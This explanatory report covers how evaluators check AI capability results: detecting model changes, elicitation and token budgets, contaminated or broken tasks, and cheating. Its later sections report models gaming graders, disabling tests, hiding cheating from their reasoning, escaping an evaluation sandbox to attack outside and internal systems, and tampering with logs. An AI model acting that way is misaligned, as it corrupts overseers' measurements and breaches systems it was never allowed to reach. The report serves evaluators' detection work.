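Evaluators can check whether a closed model has changed since an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two possible first words. Even a slight change to the model can tip it towards one of them. In experiments on small models that had been deliberately altered, the test scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The next best text-only method did so 61% of the time at a similar cost, and guessing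 would achieve 50%.

Researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### Snapshots tested before release

Outside evaluators who test a model before release often receive a checkpoint, a version saved while the developer was still working on the model. SecureBio's biology results, for example, are for a model identified as "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". The released product may have had more training, and its filters and system prompt may be different. OpenAI later released a different version of o3 from the one that produced the model's first published score on the FrontierMath test.

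Usually only the developer knows what changed between the two evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. However, METR redacted the checklist's specific wording from its public report, so other evaluators cannot judge how much the answers ruled out.

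A developer's attestation should identify the tested and released checkpoints. It should describe any training between them and any changes to the safeguards, system prompt, tools or context length, and give the developer's own scores for both versions on the same tasks. It should also commit the developer to reporting later changes for a stated period. A bare assurance of "no material changes" is much weaker, because the developer decides what counts as material.

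Training a model for one task can change its behaviour on others. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on programming examples and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test distinguished the trained model from the original more than half the time. A detectable change is not necessarily dangerous, but a developer should not assume that a model's safety results still hold after an update to its coding skills.

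Repeating every test after every change is not realistic. One hosting company, Nebius, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. The relying evaluator should ask for a new test when a change could reverse its decision, and this depends on the type of result:

- **The model failed at a dangerous task.** More training, better tools, a higher reasoning setting or a longer context could all turn the failure into a success, so any of them calls for a new test.
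- **The model succeeded at a dangerous task.** The result usually remains a sound basis for a warning. A new test is needed only if someone claims that the ability has gone.
- **The model showed or did not show a harmful tendency.** Further training could strengthen or weaken the tendency, and a new system prompt or new tools could too. Neither result should carry over without a new test.
- **The safeguards held.** Any change to the filters, the system prompt or the weights calls for a new attack, because one that failed before might now succeed.

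A new host or lower numerical precision calls for an identity test first, and then a few tasks.

The first new test can be small. An evaluator could keep a dozen private tasks for this purpose, some that the model completes about half the time and some that it narrowly fails, since these are the most likely to reveal a modest improvement. If the results change, the evaluator then runs the full test. A rerun on Mythos Preview that left out "Cooling Tower" would have missed the most important change.

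### Hashes, attestations and fingerprints

Two evaluators can compare their systems using weight hashes, signed attestations or a small fingerprint test.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. If two institutes hash their copies of a model's weights and the hashes match, the weights are identical. A developer can also share the hash of a closed model without revealing the weights. But a matching hash does not cover the system prompt or the filters, and it does not prove that the server is running that file. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

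A signed attestation is a statement with a digital signature, which shows who made it and that nobody has altered it since. It can cover things that outside tests cannot detect, such as training after the snapshot. The statement may still be false, but the developer cannot easily deny having made it.

Some processors can produce a stronger kind of attestation by running the model in a sealed area and signing a measurement of the software and weights loaded there. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests and lost less than 3% of its total output speed, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The relying evaluator still needs a trusted hash to compare with the measurement and must trust the chip maker. Providers also have to agree to offer the service.

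A fingerprint test compares behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the developer's word. On the day of its evaluation, the issuing evaluator could save the model's answers to a few dozen short private prompts. It would then give the prompts and answers to the relying evaluator, which would send the same prompts to its own system and compare the results. The issuing evaluator should also send the prompts to its own system again to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

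A clear difference would show that the two systems behave differently, but not why. A different system prompt could cause it even if the weights were identical. A match is good evidence against a large difference but weak evidence against a small one. It also applies only to the day of the test, and only if the host treats the test prompts like any others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed the fingerprint check. They treat a match with some other model as support for substitution, not proof of it.

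For a closed model, the best practical approach is probably for the developer to provide a hash and a signed attestation, and for the two evaluators to run a fingerprint test themselves. The test would catch a gross error in the attestation, which is still needed to cover changes too small for the test to detect.

### A matching table

The relying evaluator can fill in the two empty columns below, describing the system that the issuing evaluator tested in one and the system that its own decision concerns in the other. It should write "unknown" where it has no evidence. If the result is meant as reassurance, an unknown in a row that matters for that kind of result should count as a mismatch.

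| Item | System tested | System the decision concerns | Matters most for | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | | | All three kinds of result | Weight hash, or the developer's identifier and attestation |
| Reasoning setting | | | Capability | Setting recorded in the logs |
| System prompt | | | Alignment, safeguards | Full text, or a hash of it |
| Tools | | | Capability, alignment | List of tools and what each can access |
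| Safeguards | | | All three kinds of result | Version of each filter, and whether it was on |
| Context length | | | Capability | Maximum number of tokens |
| Numerical precision | | | Capability | Number format of the weights, such as 16-bit or 4-bit |
| Hosting provider | | | All three kinds of result | Company, serving software and fingerprint test |
| Date | | | Safeguards, and any hosted model | First and last day of testing, and a log of later changes |

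## Judging whether the model was pushed hard enough

Suppose the matching table has no gaps, so the institute tested exactly the system that worries the health ministry, and the model failed to take over the simulated network. Before relying on that failure, the ministry has to judge whether testers who tried harder would have got a different result. The difference can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

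### How testers raise a score

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. In the payroll task, the model may do better if the prompt includes instructions to plan the attack in stages or an explanation of how its tools work. Tools let the model check its own work. With a command line, for instance, it can try a password instead of guessing whether the password is right.

A more elaborate harness can improve each action. METR uses a simple harness called ReAct, which runs only the basic loop of command and output. It also uses one called Triframe, in which, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action is run. This takes more tokens per action, but it can stop a bad command before the model runs it.

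Compaction lets a run continue after it outgrows the model's context by replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a harness that has the model write this summary once the session passes 130,000 tokens. With compaction, testers can raise the token budget, which gives the model time to explore, notice a mistake and try another route.

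Testers can raise a model's success rate by starting several fresh runs or by letting it submit more answers within the same run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further submissions within a run raised the success rate by 25 points when the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, for example on records of successful attacks. METR (2024) recommends at least basic fine-tuning in its elicitation guidelines, partly because criminals could fine-tune a model they had stolen or downloaded. Even when the weights stay private, a developer may start selling fine-tuning as a service after the test. In 2024, AISI listed this among the changes that may call for a new evaluation.

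Refusals can hide a model's ability, as they did in SecureBio's biology tests. METR's guidelines treat a refusal as a spurious failure, one that a small amount of training would fix and that has little to do with the model's ability. Testers who can't get a version of the model without safeguards can fix the failure and rerun the task, or count the refused task as a success.

### A score for every budget

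*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, gives the most detailed published evidence on token budgets. It reports a study in which AISI and Irregular each tested models released up to the end of November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They estimated that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed.

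Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the institute would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, includes "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate attack that Mythos Preview completed. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 20 million would have reported that every model failed, including ones that could take over the whole network with a larger budget.

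The post also shows how the token budget changes a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The higher estimate is less secure because the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours as of May. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks it tested.

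A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks, which need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human needs. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The fit is loose, but the ministry can use it as a quick check. If a report says an agent failed a task that would take an expert 20 hours, and its budget was 2 million tokens, the failure is very weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

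A single score does not show how success depends on the token budget, so McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of successful runs against the tokens used. They run each attempt to the full limit, record when it first succeeds, and count how many attempts had succeeded by each smaller budget. One set of full-length runs therefore produces the whole curve. The method assumes that a model told to stop at 2 million tokens would work the same way up to that point as one given the full limit, but METR (2026) cautions in a July post on capability metrics that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its budget.

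Readers can't place most published scores on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including developers' own reports, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Where extra budget helped little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The gains below are the average improvements across the models when the budget was raised from the top of the usual published range to the highest level tested.

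| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

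HealthBench is the clearest case of extra compute making little difference. Scores hardly changed when the compute limit rose more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a server can immediately test whether a password works, but a model giving medical advice can't examine the patient or run tests to check its answer.

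The two software rows are weaker evidence because the budget didn't double in either. When AISI looked at a wider range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25%.

METR's results give a better reason to doubt that software scores keep rising with larger token budgets. In February, METR (2026) raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. However, both models date from November 2025, and most of the tasks would take a human hours at most. AISI points to a newer test, Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, so software scores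 may level off early only when the tasks are short.

### Why a rising score is a lower bound

When an institute stops an unfinished run at 50 million tokens, it can't tell whether the model would have succeeded at 60 million or never. If several other runs succeeded just before the limit, some of the unfinished ones would probably have succeeded soon after it. The measured success rate is then a lower bound on the model's success rate with more tokens.

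This reasoning works for tasks like theft, where an attacker can stop once they have the file. It is less reliable for answers that nobody can check. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small open models on competition mathematics and reported that accuracy peaked at a thinking budget of 12,000 tokens and then fell. McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer on HealthBench and then make it worse.

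In AISI's cyber tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two scores, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the danger threshold were 20%, whether the model crossed it would depend only on the budget the evaluator chose.

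It is tempting to continue the line and read off the success rate at budgets that nobody tested:

| Token budget | Success rate on the line |
|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.4% |
| 2 million | 5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35.4% |
| 660 million | 50% |
| 410 billion | 100% |

The line gives an impossible success rate at 1 million tokens, only half the number used for the lowest score. It must also fail at high token counts, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, and the two scores don't show where the actual trend starts to bend away from the line.

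Experiments have found that forecasts from early results can be too high or too low. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. Every system kept improving, but beyond a certain point each doubling of tokens added less, so a straight-line forecast would have been too high. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), research agents' best scores rose in steps with long flat stretches between them. Forecasts made from the first 5–20% of a single run, including those by strong language models, were no better than assuming that the score would stay the same.

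A relying evaluator can use the slope to decide whether to ask for a larger test, but shouldn't use it as a substitute for one. If the ministry's threshold were 35%, a result of 30% that was still rising by 5 points per doubling would be inconclusive. The institute would need to run the test again with at least 100 million tokens.

### Tuning without overfitting

Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose the institute tries 20 prompts on the same ten tasks and reports the best score. If every prompt is equally good and the model's true success rate is 40%, there is a 68% chance that at least one prompt scores seven or more out of ten. The institute would then mistake a lucky run for better elicitation. This is a form of overfitting, or tuning a method so closely to particular tasks that it does worse on others.

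The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks to read the model's answers and spot obvious problems. They try out prompts, settings and other changes on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which they do not look at until tuning is over. Only the score on the evaluation set goes into the final result.

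With 100 tasks, an institute might use 4 to explore, 72 to tune and 24 to evaluate. An evaluation set that small gives an imprecise estimate. If the model solves 12 of the tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 31% to 69%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets matters more than their share. An institute with thousands of tasks can therefore keep most of them for the evaluation set. If it has only two simulated networks, it cannot split them and has to tune on unrelated practice tasks.

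The Network also wants a record of what the testers changed in each iteration, why they changed it, and how the score moved. The testers should also keep the settings they rejected. A relying evaluator can use this record to check that nobody adjusted the prompt after seeing the evaluation tasks, and to judge how much effort the testers made. If the last ten changes made no difference on the tuning set, the testers had probably found most of what their methods could find, but if the final change added eight points, they stopped too early.

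Overfitting can lower the reported score too. Instructions that suit the tuning tasks may mislead the model on unfamiliar ones, making the evaluation score lower than a simpler prompt would have achieved. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the evaluation tasks as a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. They suggest also testing a less closely tuned agent to see whether it does better.

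### How much effort is enough

AISI's elicitation protocol ties the testers' effort to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of the people who might misuse the model. For the health ministry, the test should cover what a criminal gang could do with the model over the coming year. A defence ministry worried about a foreign intelligence service would want testers to use more elaborate harnesses and, if the service could steal the weights, to fine-tune the model.

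*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no special expertise from the operator. Tokens are also cheap. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore leaves out budgets that almost any criminal could afford.

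Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, an attempt with 5 million tokens costs £1 and succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs £100. With 20 million tokens, an attempt costs £4 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs £40. With 50 million, an attempt costs £9 and succeeds 15% of the time, and the cost per success rises to £60. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the number of tokens with the lowest cost per success, here 20 million, to get the most from an evaluation without overspending.

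Stopping there is sensible for an evaluator with a fixed budget, but it may be too early to judge how dangerous the model is. Some tasks may need 50 million tokens to solve, and a gang expecting a large ransom would not care about an extra £20. The ministry should compare the cost of a successful attack with what it is worth to the attacker. Token prices also tend to fall, so an attack that is too expensive on the day of the test may become affordable later.

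An attacker could also divide 50 million tokens into 25 short attempts. AISI's illustrative model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens. If it has that chance on every attempt at a particular network, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single long attempt. But the 5% might instead mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts wouldn't help. The ministry needs results for each task to know which is true.

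Both patterns occur in practice. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. The FrontierMath score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. A user gets the full benefit only by recognising the right answer among the ten. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the difficulty of doing this as the main limit on repeated attempts.

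Evaluators often justify a budget by showing that the score had stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

*g* = (*y*<sub>full</sub> − *y*<sub>half</sub>) / log₁₀ 2

where *y*<sub>full</sub> is the success rate at the full budget and *y*<sub>half</sub> is the rate at half of it. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if it is below 1. AISI's illustrative model would be at about 24.6% with half its budget and 30% with all of it, which gives a *g* of about 18. All ten models that AISI ran on its suite of 71 short cyber tasks were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

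The check is sensitive to chance, and a single lucky run can decide whether a curve counts as flat. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a *g* of 0.9, and two give 1.9.

A curve can also be flat for reasons unrelated to the model's limits. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that extra compute makes little difference if the tasks are too easy, or if they are all so hard that correct solutions are rare. Counting completed steps helps when the tasks are too hard, since a model that never captures the payroll file may still be getting further into the network as its budget grows. Sometimes the testers stopped too soon. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on a set of hacking tasks, but the spending cap on its runs was so low that they could hardly have shown a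 gain.

The logs should record why each run ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro only 8% did, and the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger token budget is therefore more likely to help on TerminalBench, while on SWE-Bench Pro testers would probably do better to change the prompt or the harness.

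The most direct check is to rerun some of the tasks with several times the time or token budget. *AutoDataBench* (2026) measures how well agents write training tasks for other models. The agents scored low, which might have meant that they lacked the ability or that 45 minutes was too short, so the researchers gave one agent 180 minutes on the same tasks. The agent improved most in the weakest of its three subject areas, and the ranking of the areas changed. By contrast, when METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, the result hardly changed, which is good evidence that the original budget was large enough for those tasks.

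joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, proposes a simple stopping rule: let the model spend tokens until its performance levels off or, for anyone who cares about cost, until it has spent more than a human would charge for the same work. The human price is a reasonable limit for an employer choosing between a person and a machine. It suits the health ministry less well, because a criminal who can't find a skilled hacker to hire may gladly pay more than the usual rate for a machine that does the job.

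These checks cover the budget better than they cover the testers' skill. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest asking a second team to try to beat the score, to find out whether a better harness or prompt would have worked. The guidelines also call for the original testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and to explain every failed run. A relying evaluator with access to the logs can then, without running the model, check the failed runs for problems that a minor repair would have fixed, such as an instruction that the harness cut short. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

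### A common harness or the strongest one

Comparing models calls for using the same harness and budget for each, which conflicts with pushing each model as hard as possible. If an institute spent three weeks on one model's harness and three days on the next, the difference in scores would partly reflect the institute's unequal effort.

AISI accepts low scores when it tracks progress over time. It uses a simple harness and only 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, the strongest models would solve so many of the tasks that AISI could no longer estimate their time horizons.

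A fixed token limit can distort the trend it is meant to show. AISI found that progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, which keeps the comparison fair without hiding newer models' gains.

Testing models in the same harness can also favour one of them. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using either harness for both models would have given one an advantage.

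METR's tests don't show that a developer's own harness gets the best performance from its model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was no better than ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex gave GPT-5 no clear advantage over Triframe. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon (at 50% reliability) of about 2 hours 40 minutes using its own harness and less than an hour using Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require. OpenAI's request that testers include a Codex run is reasonable as a minimum, but a Codex run alone could seriously understate a model's abilities.

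The case for maximum elicitation is stronger when the decision is about danger, because an attacker will use whatever works and has no interest in a fair comparison. The health ministry should still ask for the result from a standard harness alongside the institute's best result, and compare the two. If weeks of extra work raised the success rate from 30% to 32%, another team would probably not get much further with similar methods. If the rate rose from 5% to 30%, the score depends heavily on the testers' skill, and the ministry should expect a capable attacker to find improvements that the institute missed.

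## Checking for contaminated tasks, cheating and faulty scoring

An institute can test the right system thoroughly and still publish a misleading score because of faults in the tasks, the scoring or the way the model got its answers. This section treats four such faults separately because they leave different evidence and don't all shift the score in the same direction.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Trace in the logs |
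|---|---|---|
| Training contamination: the model saw the task or its answer in training | Raises it | The model goes straight to the answer, or uses a detail that neither the task nor its tools supplied |
| Answer found during the test | Raises it | A web search, download or stray file returns the answer shortly before the model submits it |
| Reward hacking: the model earns credit through a shortcut | Raises it if the trick works | Edits to the tests, probes of the scoring program, or a crashed server where the task called for a specific attack |
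| Broken task or grader | Usually lowers it, but raises it if the checks are too loose | The same error on every attempt, correct answers marked wrong, or incomplete ones marked right |

A health ministry should worry most about broken tasks when it wants reassurance from a failed attack, but the other three problems matter more when it wants to issue a warning based on a successful one.

### Memorised answers and faulty tests

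SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

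To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. Contamination also showed up in ordinary logs. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description never clearly asked for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

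A model that recites a fix has proved that it has seen it, but evaluators can't tell from this how much the exposure raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that exposure made success more likely, but gave no figure for the increase.

The other reason was faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of those tasks, about 82, had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score can look believable even when both problems are present.

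OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3% of the 731. If that estimate is right, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken but models pass them anyway. Loose tests could explain many of these passes, since engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Broken tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues saw almost no gain on SWE-Bench Pro from a larger token budget, because a larger budget doesn't help a model pass a test that rejects correct answers.

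### Cheating during the test

An agent with a command line or an internet connection can look for the answer instead of working it out. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old logs for successful cheating, using language models to flag cases and people to confirm them. The share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating was:

- 0.3% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks;
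- 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified from looking up newer code, and 0.2% from tricking the tests;
- 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the model has to exploit a particular known flaw in a piece of software.

These are lower bounds because the search could miss cases, and the logs date from 2025 or earlier.

CAISI gives examples of the cheating. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially built request to trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted this because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini disabled a failing check rather than fix the bug behind it. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration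 file, much as the model did in the payroll task.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none ever guessed right.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. All the models in AISI's cyber tests sometimes took prohibited shortcuts, such as searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that was not the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

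CAISI counted only cheating that worked, and on different tasks, so its lower figures don't show that cheating has become more common. Subtracting 14.1% from GPT-5.4's score would also be a mistake. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one.

In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too, so a reviewer has to look at the commands a model ran.

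One AISI case combined a broken task with cheating. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Someone who saw only the score would have taken the attempt for an ordinary failure.

### How to count a run that cheated

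METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR handles suspicious runs when it estimates a model's time horizon, usually at 50% reliability. METR runs the model six times on each task, which comes to about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacks, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. OpenAI reports that human review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

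Another careful evaluator could have reached a different number from the same logs. METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure, but it could also drop the run or let the success stand. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published all three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
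| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures prevents cheating from raising the estimate, but the estimate may then be too low, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Excluding these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but in this case it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

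Counting the runs as successes can be the right choice when the concern is an attacker, who has no rules to follow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An employer would learn little from this about the model's programming, but a bank might be worried about exactly this ability. Similarly, GPT-4o's flood of random data doesn't show whether the model can exploit the intended flaw, but a hospital would still lose its server if an attacker crashed it that way.

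Evaluators may also disagree about whether a run involved cheating. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their logs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any further information about the flaw, though its staff thought it fair for a model to download the software's source code. A strict reader of those instructions would have disqualified runs that CAISI accepted. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

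The relying evaluator should ask for the score under all three treatments and see whether its decision changes. In the payroll task, the model succeeded in five of ten attempts, one of them because of the stray setup file. Its success rate is 40% if that run counts as a failure, 44% if the institute leaves it out and 50% if it counts as a success. A ministry with a threshold of 20% does not need to choose between the treatments, because all three rates are above it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision would depend on the treatment if the threshold were 40 hours.

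### Scores from a compromised test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). He says the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

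On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover this attack. Most of the evidence for it therefore comes from OpenAI.

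A relying evaluator should discard scores from an environment like this rather than try to correct them. An agent that has read the grading code can tailor its answers to it, and altered settings could raise or lower a score. The attempts are also not independent. If agents share what they find, ten successes may be one success copied ten times, and the usual confidence intervals no longer apply.

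The logs are also weaker evidence. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Records the agents can't alter, such as network traffic or the model server's own copy of each reply, are more trustworthy.

It is also hard to say when the trouble began. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, says that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and did not stop the work or report it to their superiors. The relying evaluator should ask for the earliest date on which agents could have tampered with the test and set aside every score from that date on. The issuing evaluator would have to rebuild the environment and run new tasks with new grading code.

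The case for a warning is just as strong, because the agents did break into another company's systems and a ministry can act on that without any score.

### Checking tasks that have to stay private

Private tasks are the best protection against training contamination, but outsiders can't read them to look for faults. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its tasks and tests. A private benchmark could be just as faulty, and the health ministry would have no way of knowing.

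Private tasks can also leak when they are used. To test a closed model, an institute has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. When METR tests a model with published weights through a hosting company, it looks for a company that agrees not to retain any data. An agent with internet access might paste part of a task into a search engine. Even a contamination check like OpenAI's sends pieces of the task to the model, and sharing full logs reveals the tasks in them.

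The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of random text placed in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if they do so, and it fails if someone copies a task without the string. It also doesn't help the ministry judge whether the tasks are sound.

To check for broken tasks, the ministry could ask to see ten tasks with their solutions and grading code. It should pick them at random, because the institute would otherwise offer its best ones. If 30% of a large benchmark is broken, ten random tasks will include at least one broken task about 97% of the time. If 5% is broken, the chance is only 40%. The institute would then retire those ten and keep the rest private. CAISI similarly suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset and holding back the others.

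A vetted inspector, bound to secrecy, could read every task, solution and log. This is the most thorough check for broken tasks, and it exposes the benchmark to very few people. But it is slow. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, and at that standard a benchmark of 100 tasks would need 500 reviews. The ministry would also have to trust the inspector's judgement.

Some evaluators might prefer to use a new set of tasks for each round of testing and publish the old one. Anyone can then check past results, though often too late to affect the decision those results informed. A new set may also be harder or easier than the last, so the institute would have to run some models on both sets before comparing scores.

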